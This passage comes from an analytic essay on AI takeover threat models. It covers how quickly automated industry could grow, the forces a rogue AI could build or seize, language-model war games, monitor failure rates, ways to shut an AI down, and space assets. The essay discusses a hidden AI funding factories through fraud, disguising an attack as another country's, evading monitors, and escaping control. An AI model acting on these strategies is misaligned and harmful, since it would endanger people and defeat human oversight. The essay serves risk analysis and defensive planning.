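Delays slow growth because a half-built factory ties up steel and machinery that could otherwise be producing more. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average delay is shorter than the full construction time because builders install some materials only near the end.

The last row comes from a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption today against more consumption later. Binder does not trust it much, because countries and companies afraid of falling behind might reinvest more. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a simpler case, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

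All these figures describe an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. America makes more consumer goods and less machinery than that mix requires. In the second part of the series, Binder estimates how long the change would take, using energy output as a rough measure of the whole economy's size. With half of output reinvested and an average delay of half a year, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Machinery and metals grow much faster at the start because America makes so little of them relative to what rapid growth needs.

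### Whether the doublings would get shorter

Products usually become cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. From the history of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot numbers would have to double between one and five times for the growth rate to double. For the economy as a whole, the figure is about three doublings. They think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or even days, and note that rat populations can double in about six weeks, even though rats are much more complicated than any microbe.

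Their extrapolation goes from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, the number that could run on 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth if each used as much power as a human body. They acknowledge that factories or other equipment might get cheaper more slowly than robots do and limit overall growth.

Binder finds that industry could grow faster even without new inventions. An economy without human workers needs no offices, car parks or driver's cabs. It could also return to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which employed more people than a modern one but used less equipment per ton of steel. That makes the older mill the better choice once robot labour is cheap. Combining such changes, he estimates a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of about four to eight months.

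The slower end of that range is easier to believe. Removing what exists only for human workers gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months, and using old methods to make basic goods such as steel reduces it to a little over seven. A much shorter doubling time depends partly on replacing durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Binder's figures for how far this replacement could go are an AI model's engineering guesses and aren't based on measurements.

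Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose equipment would double in about eight months if it started work immediately. If every machine takes three months to build and install, the doubling time is ten months. Suppose better technology then makes the equipment ten times as productive. Without the delay, the doubling time would fall to under four weeks, but with the delay it would still be more than nine weeks. To grow faster than that, the economy would have to build and install machines faster as well as make them more cheaply.

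### What factories could turn out by 2030

The calculations so far give little indication of how long it would take to build the first few million robots. Denain and Rivière studied this for Epoch AI, asking what would happen if robots suddenly became so useful at the end of 2027 that demand for them was almost unlimited. They assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the factories.

| | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly output | Yearly output by end of 2030: clearly achievable | Plausible with faster expansion |
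|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no estimate | no estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | no estimate | no estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

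Humanoid robot output has continued to climb. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports the research firm IDC's count of nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Other counts vary widely, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites 19,100 for the whole world and over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Projecting this growth forward is risky because most buyers in Denain and Rivière's study wanted the robots for research or publicity, and companies would have to find them useful before buying millions.

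Denain and Rivière used wartime production to estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up manufacturing. Mobilisation for the Second World War raised the growth of American fighter plane output from 25% a year to 180%, and that of Soviet tank output from 32% to 91%. In the cases most like robots, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor (one year's output divided by the previous year's) by between 1.4 and 2.2. Drone output now grows by about 29% a year, a factor of 1.29. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 gives growth of 80% a year, which would double output every 14 months. For established kinds of robot, they estimate doubling times of 10 to 16 months after such a shock.

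Building factories would cause the first delay. China can build one in six to nine months if cost doesn't matter, while a new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

Gearboxes would probably be the next problem. Motors spin fast but with little force, so a robot's joints need precise gears, called reducers, to turn speed into force. The basic humanoid in Epoch's study uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot and cut that limit to roughly 170,000. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold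 by 2030 if demand were high enough.

Even 10 million humanoids working around the clock would put in only about as many hours as 40 million full-time workers, a little over 1% of the people now employed worldwide. Output could rise faster than these estimates once robots did much of the work of building factories, an effect the estimates leave out.

Binder's method also understates shortages of single parts, such as gearboxes, because his tables treat everything an industry makes as interchangeable. Chips are a more serious case, because expanding their production takes years and depends on a few specialised suppliers. In the fourth part of his series, Binder accepts that robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more than energy or metals would.

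### Ten doublings

If a bloc started with a thousandth of the world's industrial capacity, ten doublings would bring it slightly above today's world total, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of industrial robots in 2025 | 8 years | 80 years |
| Binder, starting from America's present mix of industries and reinvesting half | 4.3 years, then 2.3 years, then 20 months | 20 years |
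| Binder, the best mix of industries, plants run as now | 15 months | 12 years |
| Binder, improved production methods | 4–8 months | 3½ to 7 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, no improvement in robots | 1 year | 10 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, costs halve every three doublings | 1 year at first | 5½ years |
| Denain and Rivière, wartime pace for established robots | 10–16 months | 8 to 13 years |

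The last row is the least comparable, since it covers robots rather than all of industry and no war economy has sustained such growth for a decade. The growth in the row with falling costs may be too fast for a small bloc. The world has long made steel and machine tools, so a bloc that doubled its own small output would learn little more about making them cheaply.

Most of these estimates fall between about five and twenty years. That is extremely fast by historical standards, but it would give other countries several years to notice. Those countries would also be growing, and the bloc would never catch up if everyone grew at the same rate. If the bloc doubled every year while the rest of the world doubled every two years, the bloc would double in size relative to the rest of the world every two years, and would need about 20 years to catch up.

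How soon a bloc could match today's world industrial capacity depends as much on where it starts as on how fast it grows. A bloc that starts with a quarter of that capacity needs only two doublings, which would take under seven years even with the slow start Binder describes.

### Materials, energy and land

Richer ores run out first, so a growing economy would need more mining equipment for each ton of metal. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. This would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because metal mining is a very small part of the economy. Manufacturers could also switch materials, for example from copper to aluminium in power lines and motors.

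Oil is scarcer, and building enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of what remains. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would do catastrophic damage to the climate. In Binder's model, an economy that ran its plants day and night on solar or nuclear power would double in about 17 or 18 months instead of 11. These figures use the costs he projects for 2030, and the solar version includes only four hours of battery storage, which he accepts is too little. At today's costs, he puts the doubling time closer to two years than to one.

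Solar power could grow much faster with thinner, shorter-lived panels. Most of a panel's weight helps it survive decades outdoors, but an economy that doubled every few months could use thin panels that lasted a year. Binder calculates that such a system, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could produce enough energy in about ten days to replace itself. With factories and delays included, energy supply could double in ten days to a month. This would depend on a newer type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on robots to install everything. The calculation shows that energy need not prevent the economy from doubling in less than a year, but the rest of the economy might not keep up.

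A shortage of land would eventually stop this growth. Binder estimates that the world now uses about 18 terawatts of power, and that his solar panels could supply at most about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the world's land. That is 330 times as much, or a little more than eight doublings. The bloc in the example above needs only as much energy as the world uses today. Solar panels supplying all of it would cover about 0.3% of the world's land, roughly the area of Sweden. Large countries have that much empty desert, but many small ones do not.

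### Permits and buyers

Governments could refuse permission for robot factories or take years to grant it. Delay alone might not slow growth much. If buildings took an average of two years to come into use, the economy Binder models would still double in about 17 months. A refusal would stop construction where it applied, but he doubts that every government would refuse. A country that allowed the factories would soon be far richer than its neighbours, so others would feel pressure to allow them too.

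This is a strong argument that some country would allow robot factories, but a weaker argument that the country would succeed. It might not have enough machine tools, chips or electricity, and other countries could refuse to sell it any. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian states might have an advantage because they could build faster, and whether such a state could lose the race to build advanced AI but still end up with the most industry.

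Demand could also limit growth, since most people don't want a new car every month. But for several doublings of output, factories could sell machines to other factories, and armies could buy weapons. Many people are also still poor, and Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least three doublings. Demand matters even less if a misaligned AI owns the factories, because it can build whatever it wants without needing customers.

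Many economic forecasts are far lower. In simulations to 2045, RAND finds that an economy that embraces AI agents grows on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limits AI to being a tool. An economy with Binder's rate of 0.56 would grow by 75% a year. He argues that most economists forecast lower growth because they assume, often without saying so, that AI won't fully automate physical work. If a few jobs remained, people who had lost other jobs could do them. He says that if one task in twenty were left for humans, production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers.

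Binder's arithmetic is a good answer to anyone who thinks such growth is physically impossible. It is much weaker evidence about whether the growth will happen, as someone pointed out when sharing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder. The calculation starts after full automation and assumes that whoever controls the economy wants to devote most of it to growth.

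### A willing state and a hidden AI

A misaligned AI could expand fastest if a large state helped it, because it would start with that state's factories, suppliers and power stations. China is the obvious example. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the country installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, and that Chinese companies made more than half of them. About 78% of the humanoids in IDC's count went to China. Even there, the International Federation of Robotics expects installations to grow by only 5% to 10% a year until 2029. Much faster growth would require far more capable AI and probably a government that put industrial growth ahead of other goals.

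In Binder's example, investors buy robots and machinery from the ordinary economy for a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of American output every year, about what the country now spends on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1% a year, it doubles in about twelve. The difference is about seven years because the smaller investment is 130 times less, and the automated sector must double about seven times, at roughly a year each, to make that up.

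The same reasoning gives a longer wait for a hidden AI. About 0.1% of America's roughly $30 trillion economy is $30 billion a year. A rogue AI that invested the $200 million a year in METR's fraud estimate would be investing 1/150 as much. It would need about seven more doublings, bringing the total to about twenty years. This also assumes that the AI could spend all its income on factories, that suppliers would sell to it and that nobody would stop it.

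The AI would probably have to stop hiding long before then. Based on Denain and Rivière's figures, a plant that made 10,000 humanoids a year would need about 110,000 square feet, no more than many warehouses. But it would need 2% of the world's current output of planetary and cycloidal reducers, so the makers of those parts would know about a major new customer. A plant that made 10 million robots a year would take up as much space as about 20 of Tesla's largest factories. If each robot drew about a kilowatt, a million of them would need as much electricity as a large power station produces.

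An AI could instead build openly on property that human allies own, as Karnofsky suggests. It would not have to hide buildings or power lines, but the owners would have to get permits and pay taxes, and the public could see the factories grow.

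## What an AI could fight with on Earth

Factories could make an AI rich, but a government could bomb them or send soldiers to seize them. To keep them, the AI would need its own weapons, control over other people's weapons, or enough influence to prevent such an attack. How much force it would need depends on its aim. Killing everyone is far harder than making governments give in, and the most detailed public study is about killing everyone.

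### What it would take to kill everyone

RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for such a scenario. A collapse of civilisation didn't count if anyone survived it. The team considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

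A RAND team looked at whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. Some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries own. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the ways the team thought AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, or an AI could deceive leaders with false messages or sensor data, or get into the control systems without permission.

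The team found disease harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave 820,000 alive, and Vermeer says that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to spare no more than about one person in 1.6 million. The team thought that a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and an AI would have to find and kill them separately. The team could not tell whether disease was a likely route to extinction, and did not rule it out.

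The climate scenario was the strongest challenge to the team's hypothesis. Industry can make greenhouse gases that are much stronger than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. With carbon dioxide alone, people could still move towards the poles. RAND's report calls this scenario "a true extinction threat" but describes AI's contribution to it as unclear.

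An AI would also struggle to keep such a project secret. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere noticed that somebody was illegally releasing about 13,000 tons a year of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. If an AI stockpiled 300 million tons of gas and only one part in ten thousand leaked, 30,000 tons would escape. Scientists would have a good chance of noticing the leak long before the AI was ready.

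The team concluded that, in every scenario, an AI could cause human extinction only if it had four things: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to get people to help without realising what they were doing, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers died. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, but opposes halting AI development because people would lose too many benefits.

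### Defeat takes much less

The main criticism of the study is that conquerors rarely need to kill everybody. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered the next day. An AI that won control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do whatever it wanted, including killing people.

Researchers who study these risks usually separate the two outcomes. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that the term "existential risk" covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. A takeover that most people survived would be an existential risk in this sense, but it would not meet RAND's test.

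Only two of RAND's four requirements clearly apply to a takeover. The AI would need people's help and control of important physical systems. It wouldn't need a goal of killing people, and it could keep its human maintainers alive and working.

But the Dutch example makes surrender look a little too easy. Germany had already overrun much of the country and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next, and Dutch leaders could expect most people to survive an occupation. People who expected an AI to kill them would have much less reason to give up. An AI that wanted a quick surrender would therefore have to look both unbeatable and fairly merciful. It would also need enough force to keep people obedient afterwards, which could mean a large army of robots or many human collaborators.

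### Turning industry into weapons

The usual argument that factories win wars comes from the Second World War. *The American Aerospace Industry During World War II* reports the view that America's aircraft industry mattered as much to the Allied victory as success on the battlefield. According to *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*, part of a military history of American mobilisation, the country made 303,717 aircraft between January 1940 and August 1945. It made about 275,000 of them after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Average output was around 1,250 a month before the attack and more than 6,000 a month after it.

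According to the same history, this was not a miracle, because American industry started from a low point, with many idle workers and plants, and some parts of the economy had grown just as fast in peacetime. Farm output, for example, rose by about 25% during the war but by more than 28% between 1921 and 1925. Organising wartime production also took a long time. *Industrial Mobilization* dates the process from August 1939 to May 1943, and describes American troops in 1939 and 1940 training with broomsticks for rifles and trucks for tanks.

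Binder expects automated industry to remove the shortage of workers that limits such efforts. An automated economy could make every kind of weapon without hiring anyone, and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A country with a small population could then have more firepower than a much more populous one. If two economies both double every year and one starts two years earlier, it always has four times the other's production. A gap can also open without a head start. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries begin at the same size with the same technology, but one reinvests all its output and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second.

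But a country that reinvests everything makes no weapons. Suppose an AI controls a bloc whose industry doubles every year when it reinvests all its output. If the bloc does this for three years and makes only weapons in the fourth, it ends up with weapons worth eight times its original yearly output. If it instead spends half its output on weapons for the first three years and all of it in the fourth, the total is about five and a half times. Waiting produces a bigger arsenal but leaves the factories undefended for three years, which is a good reason for an AI to grow under the protection of a government that trusts it.

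Its opponents could also switch to making weapons. The United States now spends about 3% of its output on its armed forces, but at the height of the Second World War it spent about 40%. Returning to that level would multiply its military spending by about 13, which is how much an AI's industry would grow if it doubled every year for nearly four years. Governments would have to see the danger in time and convert their factories quickly, but the American record suggests that this could take years.

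Industrial strength matters most in a long war in which neither side can destroy the other's factories. American factories were out of reach of enemy bombers in the Second World War, but an AI's factories would be within range of missiles. Opponents with nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy them however many drones the AI had built. Larger economies have also lost long wars because their people tired of the war, as America did in Vietnam. An AI might not tire, but it would still have to persuade or force its opponents to stop fighting.

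### What Ukraine shows about cheap weapons

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of what mass-produced machines can do. A small attack drone that a soldier steers by video costs roughly $500. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, Royal United Services Institute, 2025) estimated that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

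Watling and Reynolds found that between 60% and 80% of these Ukrainian drones didn't reach their targets, and that most hits on armoured vehicles didn't destroy them. But the drones are cheap enough that these failures don't matter much. If a quarter of drones arrive and one hit in five destroys a vehicle, destroying one vehicle takes 20 drones, which cost $10,000 in total, while a modern tank costs several million dollars.

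Jamming often breaks the link between a drone and its operator. AI can make the drones more effective by steering them to their targets without that link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that drones that could steer themselves hit their targets about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for drones that relied on an operator. In the example above, raising the share that arrive from 25% to 75% would cut the number needed from 20 to about seven.

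Cheap drones would help a hidden AI less than these figures might suggest. The $200 million a year that METR thought rogue AIs might make from fraud would buy 400,000 such drones, but Ukraine alone made more than two million in 2024, and neither side won the war with them. Drones work best alongside artillery and soldiers, and they can't occupy a town for long. Buying hundreds of thousands would also attract attention. The war in Ukraine suggests that an AI with a state's factories could fight without many people, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could secretly assemble an army.

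### How much armies already leave to AI

An AI wouldn't have to make its own weapons if armies put it in charge of theirs. Armies have strong reasons to automate. Vision of Humanity reports an argument that machines that can fight are becoming necessary for countries short of young people. China's population may fall by 250 million by 2050, Germany struggles to recruit soldiers, and Russia has had about 1.4 million dead and wounded in Ukraine.

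Speed is another reason, since combat could become too fast for people to follow if both sides use drone swarms coordinated by machines. A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez compares a swarm to a football match with 100 players a side and 50 balls. Machines might be able to coordinate such a game perfectly, though people could not.

In 2026 militaries mostly use AI to find targets, sort intelligence and guide weapons that people have launched. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders a lot of discretion. The US government has also wanted fewer limits on its use of AI than some developers would accept. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) described the Pentagon as pressing Anthropic to allow its AI in lethal autonomous weapons.

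A rule that a person must approve each attack may have little effect if that person has no time to check the target. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the report is right, officers formally approved the strikes but left much of the decision to the system.

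Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use them. The agreement has no means of enforcement, but both governments have an obvious interest in keeping it. But an AI that advised a president could influence such a decision without access to the launch system, and this is harder to forbid.

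### War games with language models

Researchers have tested what language models do when they play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had a model control eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose daily from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began peacefully.

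All five models in the study sometimes escalated conflicts, even from a peaceful start. They tended to build up arms but rarely launched nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. This suggests that safety training helps, and that removing it from stolen weights might produce a more aggressive model.

Newer models used nuclear weapons far more often in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as rival nuclear powers. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear war was much less common. No model surrendered or fully gave in, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit and much more aggressive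 when it faced a deadline.

The two sets of results don't show that models became more warlike between 2024 and 2026, because Payne's game put two nuclear powers in a crisis from the start. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made a more useful comparison, between models and people. They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between America and China and had language models simulate the experts' teams. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' responses.

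A model may also treat a war game as fiction, where dramatic choices have no real consequences. The results are weak evidence about what an AI would do with real missiles, and we can learn little from them about takeover, since the models were playing roles researchers gave them. A misaligned AI that planned ahead would have good reason to avoid a nuclear war, which could destroy the power stations and chip plants it needed. The more direct danger is that generals may rely on an AI's advice in a crisis when nobody can reliably predict how it will react to a deadline.

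### Recognising a rogue AI

People can respond to an attack only if they know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025, in which a total of 50 participants, including seven current or former senior US officials, played the president's top security advisers. In the first half of each exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, investigators traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled, which were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

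The participants found that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise against it, perhaps to protect Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to close networks before the AI could spread. An AI that could make its attack look like China's might therefore set its strongest opponents against each other. Some measures made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

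The participants also thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down particular robots, vehicles or industrial systems. It had no plan for doing so and no list of the most vulnerable ones, and it would need help from the companies that made them, many of them foreign. RAND wrote the scenario, so the exercises can't show how likely such an attack is, but the lack of a plan is a weakness even if such an attack is unlikely.

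### Switching it off

An AI is easiest to stop while it still runs on its developer's computers. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on the website of the US congressman Ted Lieu, says that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an AI monitor at OpenAI now alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and that they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

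A quick shutdown depends on monitors detecting the attack. Anthropic tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their licence. Such chips might stop even an escaped AI, but countries would have to agree to put the mechanism in all advanced chips, and it wouldn't affect the ones already in use.

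*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened to destroy the government or humanity. It examines nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown and the release of other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

People could try to disable an AI by setting off nuclear weapons in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids below. The strongest effects of each explosion would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so hitting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Data centres might survive, because a building with metal walls and no windows can weaken the pulse tenfold. Nobody could find out how well the attack would work without trying it. It could cut off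 electricity to enormous numbers of people, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a war and retaliate. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, the attack would cripple human society and leave the AI in a stronger position than before.

Closing the internet would do less permanent damage but would still disrupt banks, emergency services, industry and armies. The government could try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but many of them are outside the United States. It could also shut down the central directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, which is run by twelve organisations, nine of them with headquarters in America. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would be harder to get around, but there are over 1,000 exchange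 points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and private links. A few exchange points carry a large share of the traffic, so closing the busiest 10 or 20 and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it, which would slow the AI but not isolate it.

These shutdowns would not delete any copies of the AI. People would still have to find the copies and organise the search without the internet.

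People might use other programs to fight a rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another kind would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. These programs could openly use whole data centres, which might give them a decisive advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal its computing power. But a program able to beat a powerful rogue AI might need so much independence that people lost control of it too. Vermeer thinks these tools look more likely to work than the alternatives, but nobody has built them.

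Cutting the electricity to particular data centres would cause far less harm than any of these measures. Vermeer mentions this option but doesn't assess it, because the paper covers only methods that could work worldwide. Power cuts would be very effective against an AI that depended on a few large sites, but much less effective against one spread over thousands of small ones. If a government removed 90% of a rogue population that doubled every six weeks, the pace in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, the population would recover in about 20 weeks. Power cuts could give the government time to search, but it would have to repeat them or stop the AI from getting new computers.

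The force needed also depends on what the AI controls. AIs on rented servers could lose their computers to a power cut, but robot factories with their own power stations and drones would have to be captured or bombed. Vermeer concludes that prevention and planning matter most, since a government that had already made arrangements with other countries and companies could use many local measures instead of one desperate global one. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more hopeful RAND paper, which argues that engineers can design practical safeguards for important infrastructure, even against a superintelligence. These safeguards would also help against human attackers, so governments would have reason to pay for them even if they thought an AI takeover unlikely.

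## What an AI could do in space

An AI might want to put weapons, computers or factories in orbit or on the Moon, where people could not easily seize them or cut off their power. Takeover scenarios rarely include this as an early step. A 2026 forum post, *ai takeover using space assets*, notes that satellites play only a minor role in such scenarios, for example gathering intelligence in *AI 2027*. In that scenario's Race ending, robots spread through the solar system only after the AI has killed nearly everyone. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, three AIs divide up space, but the fighting happens on Earth.

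Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* covers orbital weapons in a little more detail, though it is about people misusing AI rather than rogue AI. Martin sorts eight weapons technologies by how soon AI could improve them. Biological weapons and cyberattacks come first, and orbital weapons are in the last group, along with nanoweapons and advanced nuclear arms.

### Rods, asteroids and interceptors

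The best-known proposal for attacking the ground from orbit is to drop a heavy metal rod, which would do damage through its speed alone. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed. For a 10-tonne rod that hits the ground at 3 kilometres per second, this gives

½ × 10,000 kg × (3,000 m/s)² = 45 billion joules, or 45 gigajoules

A tonne of TNT releases about 4.2 gigajoules, so the rod carries the energy of roughly 11 tonnes. In 2017 an American aircraft dropped a bomb of about the same weight and power on Afghanistan. At 3 kilometres per second, a kilogram of metal carries about as much energy as a kilogram of explosive, so lifting the metal into orbit offers very little advantage over dropping a conventional bomb.

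| | Energy (gigajoules) | Equivalent in TNT |
|---|---|---|
| 10-tonne rod at 3 km/s | 45 | 11 tonnes |
| The same rod at full orbital speed, 7.8 km/s | 300 | 73 tonnes |
| Hiroshima bomb | 63,000 | 15,000 tonnes |
| 100-metre asteroid at 20 km/s | 260 million | 63 million tonnes |

Air resistance would slow a real rod well below orbital speed. Matching the Hiroshima bomb would take about 1,400 rods hitting at 3 kilometres per second, and rockets would have to lift 14,000 tonnes of metal into orbit. Rods might be useful against a few deep bunkers, but no country has announced that it has any in orbit.

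An asteroid would be far more destructive, but steering one into Earth would probably take years. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid about 160 metres across and changed its speed by only about three millimetres per second. Astronomers also already look for asteroids on a collision course. An impact could damage the AI's own factories on Earth, so it would be unlikely to try this until it had a large industry elsewhere.

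Interceptors in orbit could be more useful to an AI than bombs, because they might protect its factories from nuclear missiles. In 2025 the US government announced Golden Dome, a missile defence system that would include interceptors in space, and the Space Force began paying companies for prototypes. No country has publicly put armed interceptors into orbit yet.

Interceptors orbit the Earth, so most are in the wrong place when a missile takes off. Suppose an interceptor flies at 4 kilometres per second and has two minutes to catch a missile while its engines are still burning. It can travel 480 kilometres in that time, so it covers about one seven-hundredth of the Earth's surface. If the interceptors are spread evenly, it takes about 700 to keep one within reach of any given launch site, and 7,000 to stop ten missiles launched together from the same place. An AI with a large rocket industry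 could perhaps launch that many, but its opponents would see the interceptors going up and could threaten to attack before there were enough of them.

They could also shoot down some satellites. The United States, China, Russia and India have all destroyed satellites with missiles launched from the ground. China hit one at an altitude of 865 kilometres in 2007, and a year later the United States hit one at 247 kilometres with about three days' notice. Such attacks leave fragments that can damage other satellites, including the attacker's own. Jamming a satellite's radio signals leaves no fragments, and the US military already has mobile jammers for this.

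### Control of satellites and rockets

An AI might gain more from satellites that are already in orbit than from new weapons. *ai takeover using space assets*, written by someone with a background in space science, explores this idea through a hypothetical superintelligent AI that controls hundreds of commercial satellites but has no robots, factories or human agents on the ground. It concludes that the AI could easily cause disruption and could put some pressure on governments, but could control only limited areas temporarily.

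Losing satellites would do people only limited harm. A complete GPS failure would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of what COVID-19 cost it per day. The big stock exchanges have their own atomic clocks, so they could keep time without GPS, and less than 5% of the world's communication goes by satellite. Governments could also switch off the ground stations that the AI was using. They could repair or replace their own equipment on the ground, but the AI couldn't replace lost satellites, so its position would get steadily worse.

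This conclusion depends on the AI having no rockets. If a launch company trusted an AI to run its operations, the AI could replace lost satellites and delay its opponents' launches. One company might be enough, because SpaceX's Starlink internet network has just over 10,000 of the roughly 15,800 active satellites. A network of that size is also hard to shoot down, because no country has anywhere near 10,000 interceptor missiles, and each one can cost more than $10 million, probably several times as much as the satellite it destroys.

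Satellites are also much more valuable to an AI that has forces on the ground, because they can find targets, guide drones and keep distant units in touch. According to the same post, an American system called Maven, which uses AI to combine satellite images with other data, helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, with only a tenth of the analysts such an operation would once have required. In this case people chose to fight and used AI to make their weapons more effective. A misaligned AI would most likely get access to military satellites in the same way, by being put to use in people's own military operations.

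### Data centres in orbit

Companies have their own reasons to put AI in space. Solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight, and data centers there have no neighbors to complain about noise or electricity bills. In November 2025, a startup called Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. The same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for groups of satellites carrying its own AI chips. Investors valued Starcloud at $2.3 billion by August 2026 (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*). Google has since booked a heavy-lift rocket to launch some of its satellites (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

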